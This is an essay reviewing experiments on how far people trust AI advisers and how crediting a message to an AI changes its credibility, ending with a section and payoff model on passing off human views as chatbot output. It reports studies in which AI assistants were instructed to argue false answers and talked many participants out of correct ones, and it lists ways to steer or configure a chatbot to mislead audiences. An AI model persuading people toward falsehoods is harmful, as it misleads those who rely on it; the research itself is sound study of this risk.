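Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people a chance to discover that their adviser was unreliable. Their first three experiments worked as follows.

1. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, choosing between two options each time, and rated their confidence.
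2. They discussed four of the questions, one at a time, with an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. For some participants this answer was always right, and for others it was always wrong. In the first two experiments, a third group had an assistant that was right half the time.
3. After each conversation, participants answered the question again. Some then learned the correct answer, while others received no feedback.
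4. In a fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against the participant's original answer. The researchers recorded how many people switched to the assistant's answer.

The instructions warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct. In the first two experiments, the fifth conversation was about a question the participant was unsure of. In the third experiment, it was about the correct answer the participant had been most confident in, so anyone who switched became wrong. The table shows how often people switched.

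| Fifth conversation | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure participants, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure participants, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct participants, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct participants, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The ten-point gap in the last row could be due to chance.

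Feedback reduced trust, but only gradually. In the first experiment, when the always-wrong assistant disagreed with participants, 56% adopted its answer in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The rate fell by about seven points per correction, but this pace is uncertain because only 37 people had this assistant. The rate then rose to 61% in the fifth conversation because participants were less sure of their own answers. Given how unsure they were, Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

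Participants relied heavily on the assistant from the first conversation, and those who received feedback relied on it less once they learned that it had been wrong. Dietvorst and colleagues had found a similar pattern with statistical forecasts a decade earlier. In this study, however, many participants kept following the assistant. After the first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, although most had just followed its advice. A survey of trust in AI would therefore have underestimated their reliance on it.

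Participants also could not tell why the assistant was wrong. They rated honest errors (5.7 out of 7) and instructions from someone to mislead them (5.9) as almost equally likely. People may therefore notice that a chatbot is unreliable without suspecting that someone has instructed it to mislead them.

People who were right were less likely to be talked out of their answer if they were more confident in it. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that an AI would talk people out of a correct answer 82% of the time if they were 50% confident in it, and 60% of the time if they were 90% confident. Participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about the subject were no harder to persuade.

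### Would people follow an equally wrong human?

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues gave people either GPT-5 or another participant as an adviser. Both were told to argue for an assigned answer. When that answer was false, GPT-5 persuaded 63% of people in the final conversation, while human advisers persuaded 33%. The experiment did not include a human adviser who was wrong every time, so it cannot show whether people stop following such a person's advice sooner than a machine's.

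The researchers also did not tell participants whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Of those who talked to GPT-5, 94% guessed that it was an AI. Those who talked to a human were split almost evenly, and their guess made no detectable difference to how often the adviser persuaded them. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the humans' and used far more mathematics. Its advantage therefore most likely came from producing better arguments for false answers, which would make this a case of persuasion more than of deference.

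*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) separated the effect of the adviser from the effect of its label. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. They then saw an adviser's one-word verdict and could change their own. Some verdicts came from a neural network and some from earlier participants, and the researchers misled two of the four groups about the source. The table shows how often people changed their answer when the adviser disagreed.

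| Real source of the verdicts | Participants believed it was an AI | Participants believed it was a human |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 33% | 17% |
| Earlier participants | 32% | 11% |

(One sentence in the article's results section describes the lower-left group wrongly. The methods section makes clear that these people saw human verdicts that the researchers presented as an AI's.)

People gave way to human judgements nearly three times as often when the judgements were presented as an AI's. The network's judgements had half as much influence when they were presented as a human's. Each group had only 50 people, but the effect of the label was large and statistically clear. Differences in accuracy explain little of it, since the network was right about 66% of the time and the people whose judgements the researchers had used to train it were right about 63% of the time.

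This is the most direct evidence so far that people defer more to machines than to humans, and that someone can gain by presenting a human judgement as a machine's. The figures cover all disagreements, including those in which the adviser was right, so they are a better comparison of equally accurate advisers than of equally wrong ones.

Glickman and Sharot mainly studied whether people absorb an AI's bias. The people who supplied the training data had labelled 53% of the sets of faces "more sad", when the true figure was 50%. The network exaggerated this bias and labelled 65% of the sets "more sad". New participants judged each set before seeing the network's answer, but they still gradually came to share its bias. They labelled 51% of the sets "more sad" in the first block of trials and 61% in the last. People who saw human answers, and knew they were human, showed no such change.

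In the two mislabelled groups, the bias grew by about five percentage points. The content of the verdicts affected it more clearly than the label did, and the label's effect emerged only as the trials went on. Calling a source an AI may therefore do more to make people agree with it on the question at hand than to change how they judge for themselves later.

In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots were going right. They worked with an accurate algorithm, a biased one and an erratic one. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had shifted their judgements equally. A third experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion, which depicted financial managers as white men in 85% of its pictures of them. After seeing some of these pictures, participants picked a white man as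 the likeliest financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. Neither experiment compared the AI's influence with a person's, and photographs chosen by a biased editor might have had the same effect.

Other experiments also found an effect of the label. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) tested 52 people, who looked for a faint pattern in one of two noisy images and then received advice. They switched to the adviser's answer more often when they thought it came from a computer algorithm than when they thought it came from another participant, although the two advisers were equally accurate. PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* reports on research in which people changed their answers more often, and felt less sure of them, when they believed their partner was a machine.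 They performed equally well with either partner.

These tasks involved quick visual judgements or simple decisions, which people may reasonably expect a computer to do very well. None involved moral or political opinions.

Medical advice is closer to what people ask chatbots for. A 2025 paper by Shruthi Shekar and colleagues states its conclusion in its title, *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. But as PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* points out, the doctors' answers came from an online forum where doctors usually volunteer, and were probably not their best. The study compared AI advice with doctors' real replies, so it cannot show whether people would have trusted equally inaccurate advice less if it had come from a doctor.

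### Why people accept wrong advice

Fluent wording may be one reason people follow wrong AI advice. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, some participants had no conversation and saw only a message stating which answer was correct. In the final round, where the advice was always false, 17% of them adopted it, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. The difference could be due to the arguments in the conversation as well as its style. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. Fluency is not necessary, however, because the AI label made people much more likely to accept the verdicts on the faces, which contained no argument.

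People may also follow wrong advice because chatbots sound too sure. UC Irvine's *People overestimate reliability of AI-assisted language tools* (2025) describes research led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers, which found that people generally think language models' answers are more accurate than they are. Steyvers calls the difference between models' knowledge and people's perception of it the "calibration gap". A separate "discrimination gap" concerns how well people and models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, the ability that Ana had and Ben lacked. Users judged accuracy better when phrases expressing uncertainty were added to the answers, so confident wording is at least part of the problem.

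People also attribute confidence to machines that haven't expressed any. In the first experiment by Colombatto and Fleming, 113 participants watched a "robot" and another person search for patterns in noisy images, and guessed how confident each was in its choices. The two performed identically, but participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 out of 100 and the person's at 46. The gap was smaller and not statistically significant when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

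In a further experiment, participants watched one algorithm perform well and another perform poorly, then saw both perform equally well. The algorithm that had done better at first now seemed more confident, so people appear to infer a machine's confidence from what they already believe about its accuracy. Euro Security's *When machines seem more credible than humans* (2026) reported that this research had shown that people find answers from ChatGPT or Gemini more credible than identical human answers. But the experiments used neither chatbot, and they mainly measured how confident an agent seemed, not how credible people found it.

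People may also accept an answer to avoid the work of checking it. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes an experiment in which users solving reasoning problems usually asked ChatGPT a question once and accepted the answer. According to PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, they thought they had solved about 17 of 20 problems but had solved about 13. That was still about three more than an earlier group solved without AI, so relying on ChatGPT helped them.

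Saving effort doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because paying people for accuracy didn't largely solve the problem. Payment helped only a little with the film questions, and in Shaw and Nave's third experiment a faulty chatbot still lowered accuracy when people received both payment and feedback on each question. However, ten cents is a weak incentive, and people can't work out the colour of a turtle in a film they haven't seen by thinking harder.

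The evidence is strongest for lack of feedback, because Jones and colleagues randomly assigned feedback in their third experiment. Among participants who were confident in the right answer, feedback reduced the share who switched to the always-wrong assistant's answer from 48% to 21%. In the first four conversations, participants without feedback adopted 81% of the true answers that an assistant argued for against their own view, but only 48% of the false ones. Yet they did not conclude that the assistant giving the false answers was unreliable.

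## Does a message gain or lose credibility when it is credited to an AI?

The AI label made people much more willing to accept the verdicts on faces in Glickman and Sharot's study, but each verdict was a single word. Opinions about politics, health or a quarrel between friends usually come with reasons, so the label may matter less for them. Researchers have therefore also tested the label on longer texts, including policy arguments, medical advice, apologies and short stories.

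A label experiment is the most direct test of whether crediting a message to an AI makes it more credible. Everyone reads the same text, and the researchers randomly assign which author each group is told wrote it, so any difference between the groups' responses, apart from chance, must come from the stated author.

To isolate the effect of crediting a message to an AI, a study has to keep the words the same and change the stated author. Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes a study by Zakary Tormala and colleagues that did this. It also describes a study by Robb Willer and colleagues, who gave people political messages without naming an author and found that AI-written and human-written messages were about equally persuasive. Those messages differed in wording as well as authorship, so the result doesn't show whether crediting a message to an AI changes its credibility.

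An AI label can lower readers' opinion of a message they would otherwise prefer. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, readers who did not know the sources rated AI-generated pro-vaccination messages above those the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had used, but readers who knew the sources preferred the agency's messages.

As in the experiments on advice, the result also depends on which human the researchers compare the AI with. Some researchers add a group that sees the message with no author named, which is how people see much of what they read online.

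### Arguments against the reader's own politics

A message gains credibility from an AI label most clearly when it argues against the reader's view. In *Receptive to AI*, Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) ran four experiments with more than 2,000 participants. They preregistered their methods and analyses for all four before collecting the data. Everyone in an experiment read the same argument against a position they held.

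The first two experiments used an argument about universal healthcare. Some participants believed that ChatGPT had produced it. The others believed that it came from another participant in one experiment, and from a human expert on the subject in the other. The table shows their average ratings.

| How the source seemed | ChatGPT / another participant | ChatGPT / an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | 4.14 / 4.64 | 4.21 / 5.06 |
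| Informative | 6.16 / 5.30 | 6.35 / 5.82 |
| Intent on persuading | 5.17 / 5.59 | 5.26 / 6.54 |

Participants found ChatGPT more informative than the expert and much less intent on persuading them. Expertise usually makes a source more credible, but an expert who argues against the reader's view may look like an advocate for the other side.

In the third experiment, Lu and colleagues credited an argument about vaccination to either Bard, then Google's chatbot, or a social media influencer. People who believed Bard had written it were more receptive to it and more willing to share it and look for further information. In the fourth, about gun control, the stated author was either PaLM 2, another Google model, or an advocacy group. The AI label again made people more receptive, and made them feel slightly warmer towards their political opponents, whom they rated at 40.5 on a "feeling thermometer",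 compared with 36.0 when the argument was credited to the advocacy group.

According to Stanford's report, Tormala thinks people stop listening to an opponent because they assume the opponent is uninformed, biased and trying to win. They are less likely to assume this of an AI. In the influencer experiment, participants' impressions of bias, knowledge and persuasive intent statistically accounted for the effect of the label.

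An influencer and an advocacy group have obvious agendas, so the results on sharing and on feelings towards opponents may reflect distrust of those sources as much as trust in AI. People can also be receptive to an argument without accepting it, and Lu and colleagues report only what they describe as preliminary evidence that the label helped to change attitudes. Tormala pointed out that the experiments did not depend on whether the arguments were accurate, so the same openness could help misinformation to spread.

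An earlier experiment on fact-checking points to a similar advantage but suggests a different explanation. People tend to believe a fact-check that helps their own party and doubt one that harms it. In *How Can We Fight Partisan Biases in the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, Moon, Chung and Jones-Jang (2023) credited fact-checks about COVID-19 to human experts, an AI or a consensus of users. Partisanship affected credibility ratings less when the label named an AI than when it named experts. The user-consensus label also had this effect, so some of the AI label's advantage may come from removing the experts, whom partisans had learned to see as taking sides during the pandemic.

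### When readers think the AI takes sides

If people listen to an AI because it seems neutral, convincing them it is partisan should make them listen less. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026 in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

1. Participants chose between pairs of statements about the economy. In each pair, one statement was a common belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control increases the supply of affordable housing.
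2. The researchers assigned each person one misconception that the person held, and divided the sample at random into four groups. One group saw no warning. Another read that AI systems can be biased, with no mention of a direction. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party. The fourth read a similar warning, along with facts about Sam Altman's political donations and statements and a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.
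3. Everyone then exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT, running the model GPT-4.1, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view.
4. Participants stated their view again.

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder partisan warning and 0.86 after the stronger one. The stronger warning cut persuasion by 28%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) of 16–40%. Among people who had agreed strongly with a misconception, 34% abandoned it entirely when they saw no warning, compared with 22% after the stronger warning.

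Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the general one did, so the thought that ChatGPT favoured the other party put people off more than the thought that it might be biased in some way. People who had seen the stronger warning still paid attention, and they wrote more and argued back more than the control group. They also reported slightly less trust in AI chatbots in general and were less willing to let one challenge their opinions again.

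Everyone knew they were talking to ChatGPT, and its replies varied with what each person wrote, so this was not strictly a label experiment. DiGiuseppe and Robison also did not test a similar warning about a human adviser, which might have reduced persuasion as much or more. But their experiment changed perceived neutrality directly, whereas Lu and colleagues inferred its importance from ratings. Most of the persuasive effect remained even with the stronger warning, which suggests that ChatGPT's arguments mattered more than its reputation for neutrality.

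DiGiuseppe and Robison note that President Donald Trump has frequently called AI "woke", while prominent Democrats have raised the possibility that models reproduce biases against social groups. Among participants who saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their own party. The partisan warnings, which consisted of a short paragraph and a genuine photograph, made both sides more suspicious, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant.

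### Policies without strong camps

Lu and colleagues chose subjects on which people already had strong views, but Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) used less familiar ones in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Their 1,601 American participants each read about one of four proposals, on geoengineering, importing medicines, paying college athletes or making social media platforms liable for content. A model wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. Participants were told that the author was an "expert AI model" or a human "policy expert", or were not told who the author was.

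The messages moved support for the policies in the intended direction by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the label made no significant difference to this shift. People who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label (95% confidence interval: from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more) and 0.11 points more than those who saw no label (from 1.73 less to 1.96 more). The label also made no significant difference to how accurate people found the messages or how willing they were to share them.

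The confidence intervals are narrow enough to make the failure to find a difference informative. They largely rule out the possibility that an AI label added more than about one point compared with an expert's name, or two points compared with no name, to a message that moved people by almost ten. A somewhat larger loss remains plausible. When Gallegos and colleagues removed participants who had not believed the label, the estimated disadvantage of the AI label compared with the expert label grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance.

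Older participants reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one, by an estimated 3.13 points. This difference was only narrowly significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the result needs repeating. Party, education, knowledge of the subject and experience with AI made no detectable difference.

Two features of the design may have kept the effect small. Both labels claimed expertise, so readers may have responded to the word "expert" regardless of what followed it. The messages also consisted of evidence and logical argument, which may persuade people whoever supplies them. Gallegos and colleagues also note in their preprint that they collected the responses on 1 and 2 July 2024, when many people had less experience of chatbots than they do now.

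Among participants who saw no author label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Many readers therefore do not assume that a human wrote an unlabelled text, at least when it is a well-organised policy argument in an online survey.

### Facts, headlines and swapped labels

Fact-checks also seem to work whether they are credited to humans or to AI. Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three online experiments with 3,978 people. Participants saw fact-checks described either as the work of humans or as AI-assisted, meaning that an AI had written the whole check or retrieved one written by a human. The fact-checks still made participants better at telling true claims from false ones when they knew an AI was involved.

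People rate headlines as slightly less accurate when they are credited to an AI. In *News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less*, a study done before the release of ChatGPT, Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues (2022) showed 3,029 Americans real headlines, half true and half false, labelled as the work of either human reporters or "AI reporters". Participants rated the accuracy of each headline from 1 to 4. The AI label lowered the ratings of 41 of the 42 headlines, true and false alike, so it made readers more doubtful without making them much better at spotting falsehoods.

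The average effect of crediting a headline to an AI was tiny, at 0.076 points on the four-point scale, or about 7% of a standard deviation. Longoni and colleagues incorrectly describe this coefficient as 7.6 percentage points. The same participants trusted AI reporters far less than human ones, at 2.57 compared with 3.30 on a five-point scale, a difference of about 80% of a standard deviation. Asking only about trust in reporters would have suggested a serious problem for automated news, even though participants judged the headlines almost identically.

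In a second experiment, 1,005 people saw some headlines with the AI label and some with the human one. The effect on perceived accuracy was 0.145, nearly twice as large as in the first experiment. Seeing both labels probably drew attention to the difference between them.

Direct comparison may also help to explain one of the largest losses of credibility in this literature. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) gave paid online workers pairs of texts, one by a human and one by an AI, and asked which was better. The pairs were Wikipedia introductions and AI rephrasings of them, news summaries, and persuasive paragraphs on subjects such as banning the sale of petrol cars. Some workers saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. The table shows how often workers preferred the text that a human had actually written.

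| | Labelled as human | No labels | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductions | 64.8% | 48.8% | 31.6% |
| Summaries | 60.8% | 45.0% | 23.5% |
| Persuasive paragraphs | 63.7% | 48.9% | 31.6% |

Workers slightly preferred the AI's texts when they saw no labels, and they could barely distinguish them from the human-written ones. When labels were shown, they preferred whichever text was labelled as human-written. The human-written persuasive paragraphs received half as much support when credited to an AI as when labelled correctly.

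The study's design probably exaggerates how much a writer would lose by crediting a view to an AI. When workers saw the swapped labels, they compared a text labelled as AI with one labelled as human, so two labels changed at once. Outside the study, people who read an argument credited to ChatGPT seldom see one credited to a human beside it. Workers also had to choose one text, so a slight preference for human writing counts as much in these percentages as a strong one. For the persuasive paragraphs, they were asked which one supported the argument better, not whether either changed their mind.

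### Advice and argument about health

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) tested an AI label against nursing, one of the most trusted professions. In July 2025, the researchers showed 1,502 American adults three fictional conversations in which someone asked for advice about eating eggs while trying to lower their cholesterol, chest discomfort, or freezing their eggs to preserve fertility. The adviser was a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT.

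On a five-point scale, participants rated the credibility of the advice on cholesterol and chest discomfort at 3.53 when it came from the nurse, 3.13 from the AI nurse and 3.21 from ChatGPT. The gap was narrower when they rated, on a four-point scale, whether the person should follow the advice (3.36, 3.20 and 3.22). Describing the AI as a medical specialist did not raise its ratings.

Whether the advice was expected affected its credibility about as much as the AI label did. Landrum and colleagues wrote two versions of each conversation, one about chest discomfort and the other about cholesterol. One version gave the advice most people expect, such as going straight to hospital with chest discomfort. The other gave accurate but surprising advice, such as treating acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The expected advice scored 3.46 for credibility and the surprising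 advice 3.12. This gap was more than twice as large for chest discomfort as for cholesterol, while the AI label lowered credibility by about the same amount for both.

The conversation about fertility came in neutral, conservative and liberal versions. Participants did not see less political bias in advice from an AI than in advice from a nurse, although Landrum and colleagues had predicted that they would, in line with the machine heuristic. Most participants saw no political bias in any of the advice, so an AI had little chance to benefit from seeming more neutral.

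The nurse's advantage also depended on the reader. People more sceptical of medicine, such as those who believed they understood their own health better than most doctors do, rated the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18) and the human nurse as less benevolent (−0.13). Their scepticism was not clearly related to how competent they thought ChatGPT was. The correlations are weak and come from exploratory analyses, but they suggest that an AI label could help most with people who least respect the human expert, which would fit the results on political opponents.

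Landrum's participants judged advice to fictional people, whereas Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, tried to change people's own beliefs. Their 554 participants were British and American adults with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, each of whom had described a conspiracy theory they believed. Some discussed an unrelated subject with a chatbot, and the rest debated their theory with Claude Sonnet 4 for three rounds. Half of the debaters knew they were talking to an AI, and the other half believed their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training.

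To make the cover story convincing, the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes and ran the experiment only during office hours. A second copy of the model rewrote the replies in a more human tone for both groups, so that the style would not depend on the label.

Ballot and colleagues found that confidence in a conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points out of 100 among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 among those who believed they were talking to a human. The difference was 5.88 points after statistical adjustment. They had expected the AI label to help, because people might feel less threatened by a machine and less inclined to argue with it. Instead, participants saw the AI as less neutral than the supposed human and as more of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. The difference in perceived neutrality statistically accounted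 for much of the difference in persuasion.

Ballot and colleagues' study has some limitations. They excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Those who remained in the group told that their partner was human had believed a false story, so they may have been easier to persuade in general, while the AI group faced no such test. The excluded people were similar to the others in age, education and initial belief, but the researchers could not compare them on gullibility. Participants also rated neutrality after the debate, so some may have called the AI biased because they had resisted its arguments. The human tone of the replies may also have seemed odd coming from an AI.

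Ballot and colleagues also report that an earlier experiment by Boissin and colleagues, which had nearly the same design but covered conspiracy theories of all kinds, found no meaningful difference between the labels. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when the subject is their own health, and that people may have become warier of chatbots since the earlier experiment. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research by Ji and Zhang in which labelling corrections of health misinformation "AI-written" also made them less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this.

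### Apologies and stories

A personal message tells the recipient something about the sender, so crediting it to an AI changes its meaning as well as its apparent author. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email in one of several personal and professional situations. They told one group that the sender had written the message alone, a second that an AI had generated it, and a third that it could be either. They told a fourth group nothing about its origin.

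People who knew that an AI had generated the message formed a much worse impression of the sender. Molnar, writing in The Conversation about this research and a further experiment, reports that they used words such as "lazy" and "insincere", while people who believed that the sender had written the same text used words such as "genuine" and "thoughtful". Participants who used AI at least every other day judged senders only slightly less harshly than participants who rarely or never used it.

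Zhu and Molnar explain the penalty with signalling theory, in which a signal is more believable if it takes effort to send. An apology that took an hour to write is evidence of remorse because someone who felt none would be unlikely to spend that long on it. The same words generated by a chatbot in seconds don't provide that evidence. They also describe an experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which readers were less willing to forgive someone who had used AI to write an apology. The effect was weaker if the AI had only translated the text or corrected its grammar, which fits the theory because the thought behind the apology was still the sender's.

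*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that participants saw AI-labelled messages as a weaker guide to the sender's moral character. They read a message of apology or blame, with or without an AI label, and estimated how likely it was to come from a warm person and from a cold one. If the effect is equally strong for both kinds of message, an AI label should weaken both the good impression an apology gives of its sender and the bad impression an accusation gives.

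The penalty applies only if the recipient thinks of AI. Zhu and Molnar set out what a recipient who was unsure of the author should feel about the sender:

impression = (probability of human author × impression of human author) + (probability of AI author × impression of AI user)

Participants who read nothing about a message's origin rated its sender as highly as those who knew the sender had written it, as if there were no chance that AI had been used. Yet 46% of participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. A recipient who considers both origins possible should give a rating in between. For example, someone who would rate a sender 6 out of 7 for writing a message personally and 3 for generating it should give 4.5 if the two seem equally likely. Even participants who read that the author could be either a human or AI gave ratings closer to those for a human author.

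Readers of fiction and poetry also prefer a human author. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, found that people rated creative writing lower if they believed an AI had written it or helped to write it. According to the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business, the average drop across all the experiments was 6.2%. Raj and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the penalty, but it persisted. Statistically, it came from readers finding the work less authentic.

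People may rate a work lower when it is credited to an AI but still value it as much in practice. Abel, of Bowdoin College, reports an experiment in which 654 people read part of a short story labelled as written by either a human or an AI. Those who saw the AI label rated the story lower, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to give as much money and do as much work to finish it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

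### Why the results differ

The table sets out the direction of the effect for each kind of message and the human alternative, if the researchers named one.

| Kind of message | Effect of crediting it to an AI | Compared with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested politics | Readers more open to opposing views | Influencer, advocacy group | Lu and colleagues |
| Less contested policy | No detectable change in persuasion | Policy expert, no label | Gallegos and colleagues |
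| Technical fact | Fact-checks still work; headlines seem very slightly less accurate | Human fact-checkers, reporters | Chae and Tewksbury; Longoni and colleagues |
| Health advice | Less credible and less persuasive | Nurse, student, journalist, trainee social worker | Landrum and colleagues; Ballot and colleagues |
| Personal message | Much worse impression of the sender | Sender writing alone | Zhu and Molnar |
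| Creative work | Lower ratings, but no less time or money | Human author | Raj and colleagues; Abel |

The results vary partly because researchers measured different things. Labels tend to have large effects on opinions about the author, smaller ones on opinions about the text, and often none on what people go on to believe or do. Someone asked about an AI reporter has only the label to judge, while someone asked about a headline can also consider what it says and what they already know. The debates about conspiracy theories are an important exception, where the label changed firmly held beliefs.

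What readers want from an author probably explains more. In a political dispute, they want to hear from someone with nothing to gain, and an AI can seem closer to that than an activist does. Someone checking a fact mainly wants it to be right, and will accept it from a human or an AI if the evidence is good. The recipient of an apology wants the sender to mean it, and many readers of a story want it to come from another person's experience. A more accurate model wouldn't provide either of these. Patients want knowledge, and people do credit AI with it, but participants in Landrum's experiment credited a nurse with more knowledge and more benevolence.

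Perceptions of neutrality can favour either the AI or the human source. Lu's participants thought AI was more neutral than the human alternative and were more receptive to it, while Ballot's thought it was less neutral and were less persuaded by it. The human alternatives differed, since a journalist or a trainee social worker has less obvious reason to promote a view on vaccines than an advocacy group has on guns. AI's reputation may also have changed between the studies. Lu and colleagues used the names of Google models that Gemini has since replaced, and Ballot's participants had lived through several more years of news about chatbots that invent facts or manipulate their users.

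When someone posts a chatbot's answer in an argument, readers can judge both the view and the person who posted it. They might find the view more neutral because an AI produced it, but still think the person lazy for not making the case themselves. Neither set of experiments tested this situation, because the ones on political arguments had no person posting the AI's answer and the ones on personal messages had no disputed view.

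## When does it pay to present a human view as an AI's?

Passing off a human view as AI output means attributing to an AI a view that a human wrote, dictated or deliberately steered a model to give. This may change how credible the view seems, but the speaker also gives up credit for it and risks being found out. Whether the speaker benefits depends on the audience, the speaker's own reputation and how they obtained the text.

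### Five ways to obtain the text

A March 2025 post on the programming blog ploeh describes people who use chatbot answers as evidence that they are right, a habit it calls "appeal to aithority". One example is a screenshot in which a model rates the programming language F# above C#. The post warns that the person may have asked a leading question, asked five or six times until they got the answer they wanted, or cut earlier instructions out of the screenshot. The table lists these methods and two others in which the human supplies the whole view.

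| Method | What the person does | Is "an AI wrote this" true? |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Writes the text, or edits a screenshot, and names a model as the author | No |
| Dictation | Tells a model what view to express and has it produce the words | Yes, but misleading |
| Steering | Asks a leading question or hints at the answer they want | Yes, but misleading |
| Selection | Asks repeatedly and shows only the best answer | Yes, but misleading |
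| Configuration | Gives a model standing instructions in advance, so that it favours a position | Yes, but misleading |

Inventing an AI's opinion is lying, but a speaker can use the other methods to mislead people without saying anything false. "ChatGPT thinks the landlord is right" may accurately describe what appeared on the screen, but listeners will assume that ChatGPT was asked a fair question and could have answered differently. If the speaker adds "I just asked who was right", that is a lie too. Publishing the full conversation removes most of the deception, at least for anyone who reads it.

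The methods also differ in how much the model contributes. A dictated answer is no evidence of what the model would otherwise have produced, while a selected answer is one the model gives at least occasionally. If that answer is very rare, trying other models may be quicker than repeating the question. Bailey (2025), in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, suggests that people may "shop" for models that match their existing views.

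Configuring an AI lets a person benefit from a false statement without making it themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* describes one experiment in which participants could report ten die rolls themselves or delegate the reporting to a machine. Some who delegated only had to tell the machine whether to aim for accuracy or profit. The paper's main finding was that people can become more dishonest when they delegate. Similarly, someone who would not forge a chatbot's answer might be comfortable telling a chatbot to be "sceptical of landlords" and quoting the result.

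### A simple payoff condition

An illustration can show how the gains and costs combine. False attribution pays if:

*V*(*a*<sub>AI</sub> − *a*<sub>H</sub>) + *B* − *C* − *dL* > 0

- *V* is the value to the speaker of being believed.
- *a*<sub>AI</sub> and *a*<sub>H</sub> are the chances that the audience believes the view when the speaker credits it to an AI and to a human.
- *B* is the blame the speaker avoids.
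- *C* is the credit the speaker gives up.
- *d* is the chance of exposure, and *L* is what exposure would cost.

Suppose being believed is worth 100 to the speaker, and the AI label raises the chance of being believed from 45% to 55%. The label is then worth 10. If the speaker also avoids blame worth 5 and gives up credit worth 8, the gain before any risk of exposure is 7. Suppose exposure would mean a loss of 40. At a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss is 4, which leaves a net gain of 3. At 20%, the expected loss is 8, which leaves a net loss of 1. The speaker breaks even at 17.5%.

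These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured all the quantities for the same audience, but the label experiments suggest when the first term is positive. An advocacy group addressing its political opponents starts with a low *a*<sub>H</sub>, so an AI label may help it. A policy expert writing about an unfamiliar proposal gains roughly nothing from the label, so false attribution is worthwhile only if the blame avoided exceeds the credit lost plus the expected harm from exposure. For a nurse giving health advice, the first term is probably negative.

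The loss from exposure, *L*, depends on the method and the speaker. A newspaper columnist who forges a screenshot could lose their job. Someone who steered a real conversation can show it when challenged and insist that the question was fair. Someone using an anonymous account can abandon it, so *L* is close to zero, and in the example the speaker gains almost 7 however likely exposure is. Misleading methods and anonymous accounts should therefore be more common than forgeries by people with reputations to protect.

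Speakers can also ask a model a fair question and publish its answer. This gives them the same credibility without any deception that could be exposed, so presenting a human view as an AI's makes sense only if the model's answer would not help them or they do not want to risk finding out.

### Can a speaker shift the blame to an AI?

In September 2025, President Trump said that a video of someone throwing bags out of a White House window was "probably AI-generated", although his staff had confirmed it was real. He added, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune: "If something happens really bad, just blame AI." Trump was disowning a recording rather than an opinion, but the motive he described is the *B* in the payoff condition. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether blaming AI works.

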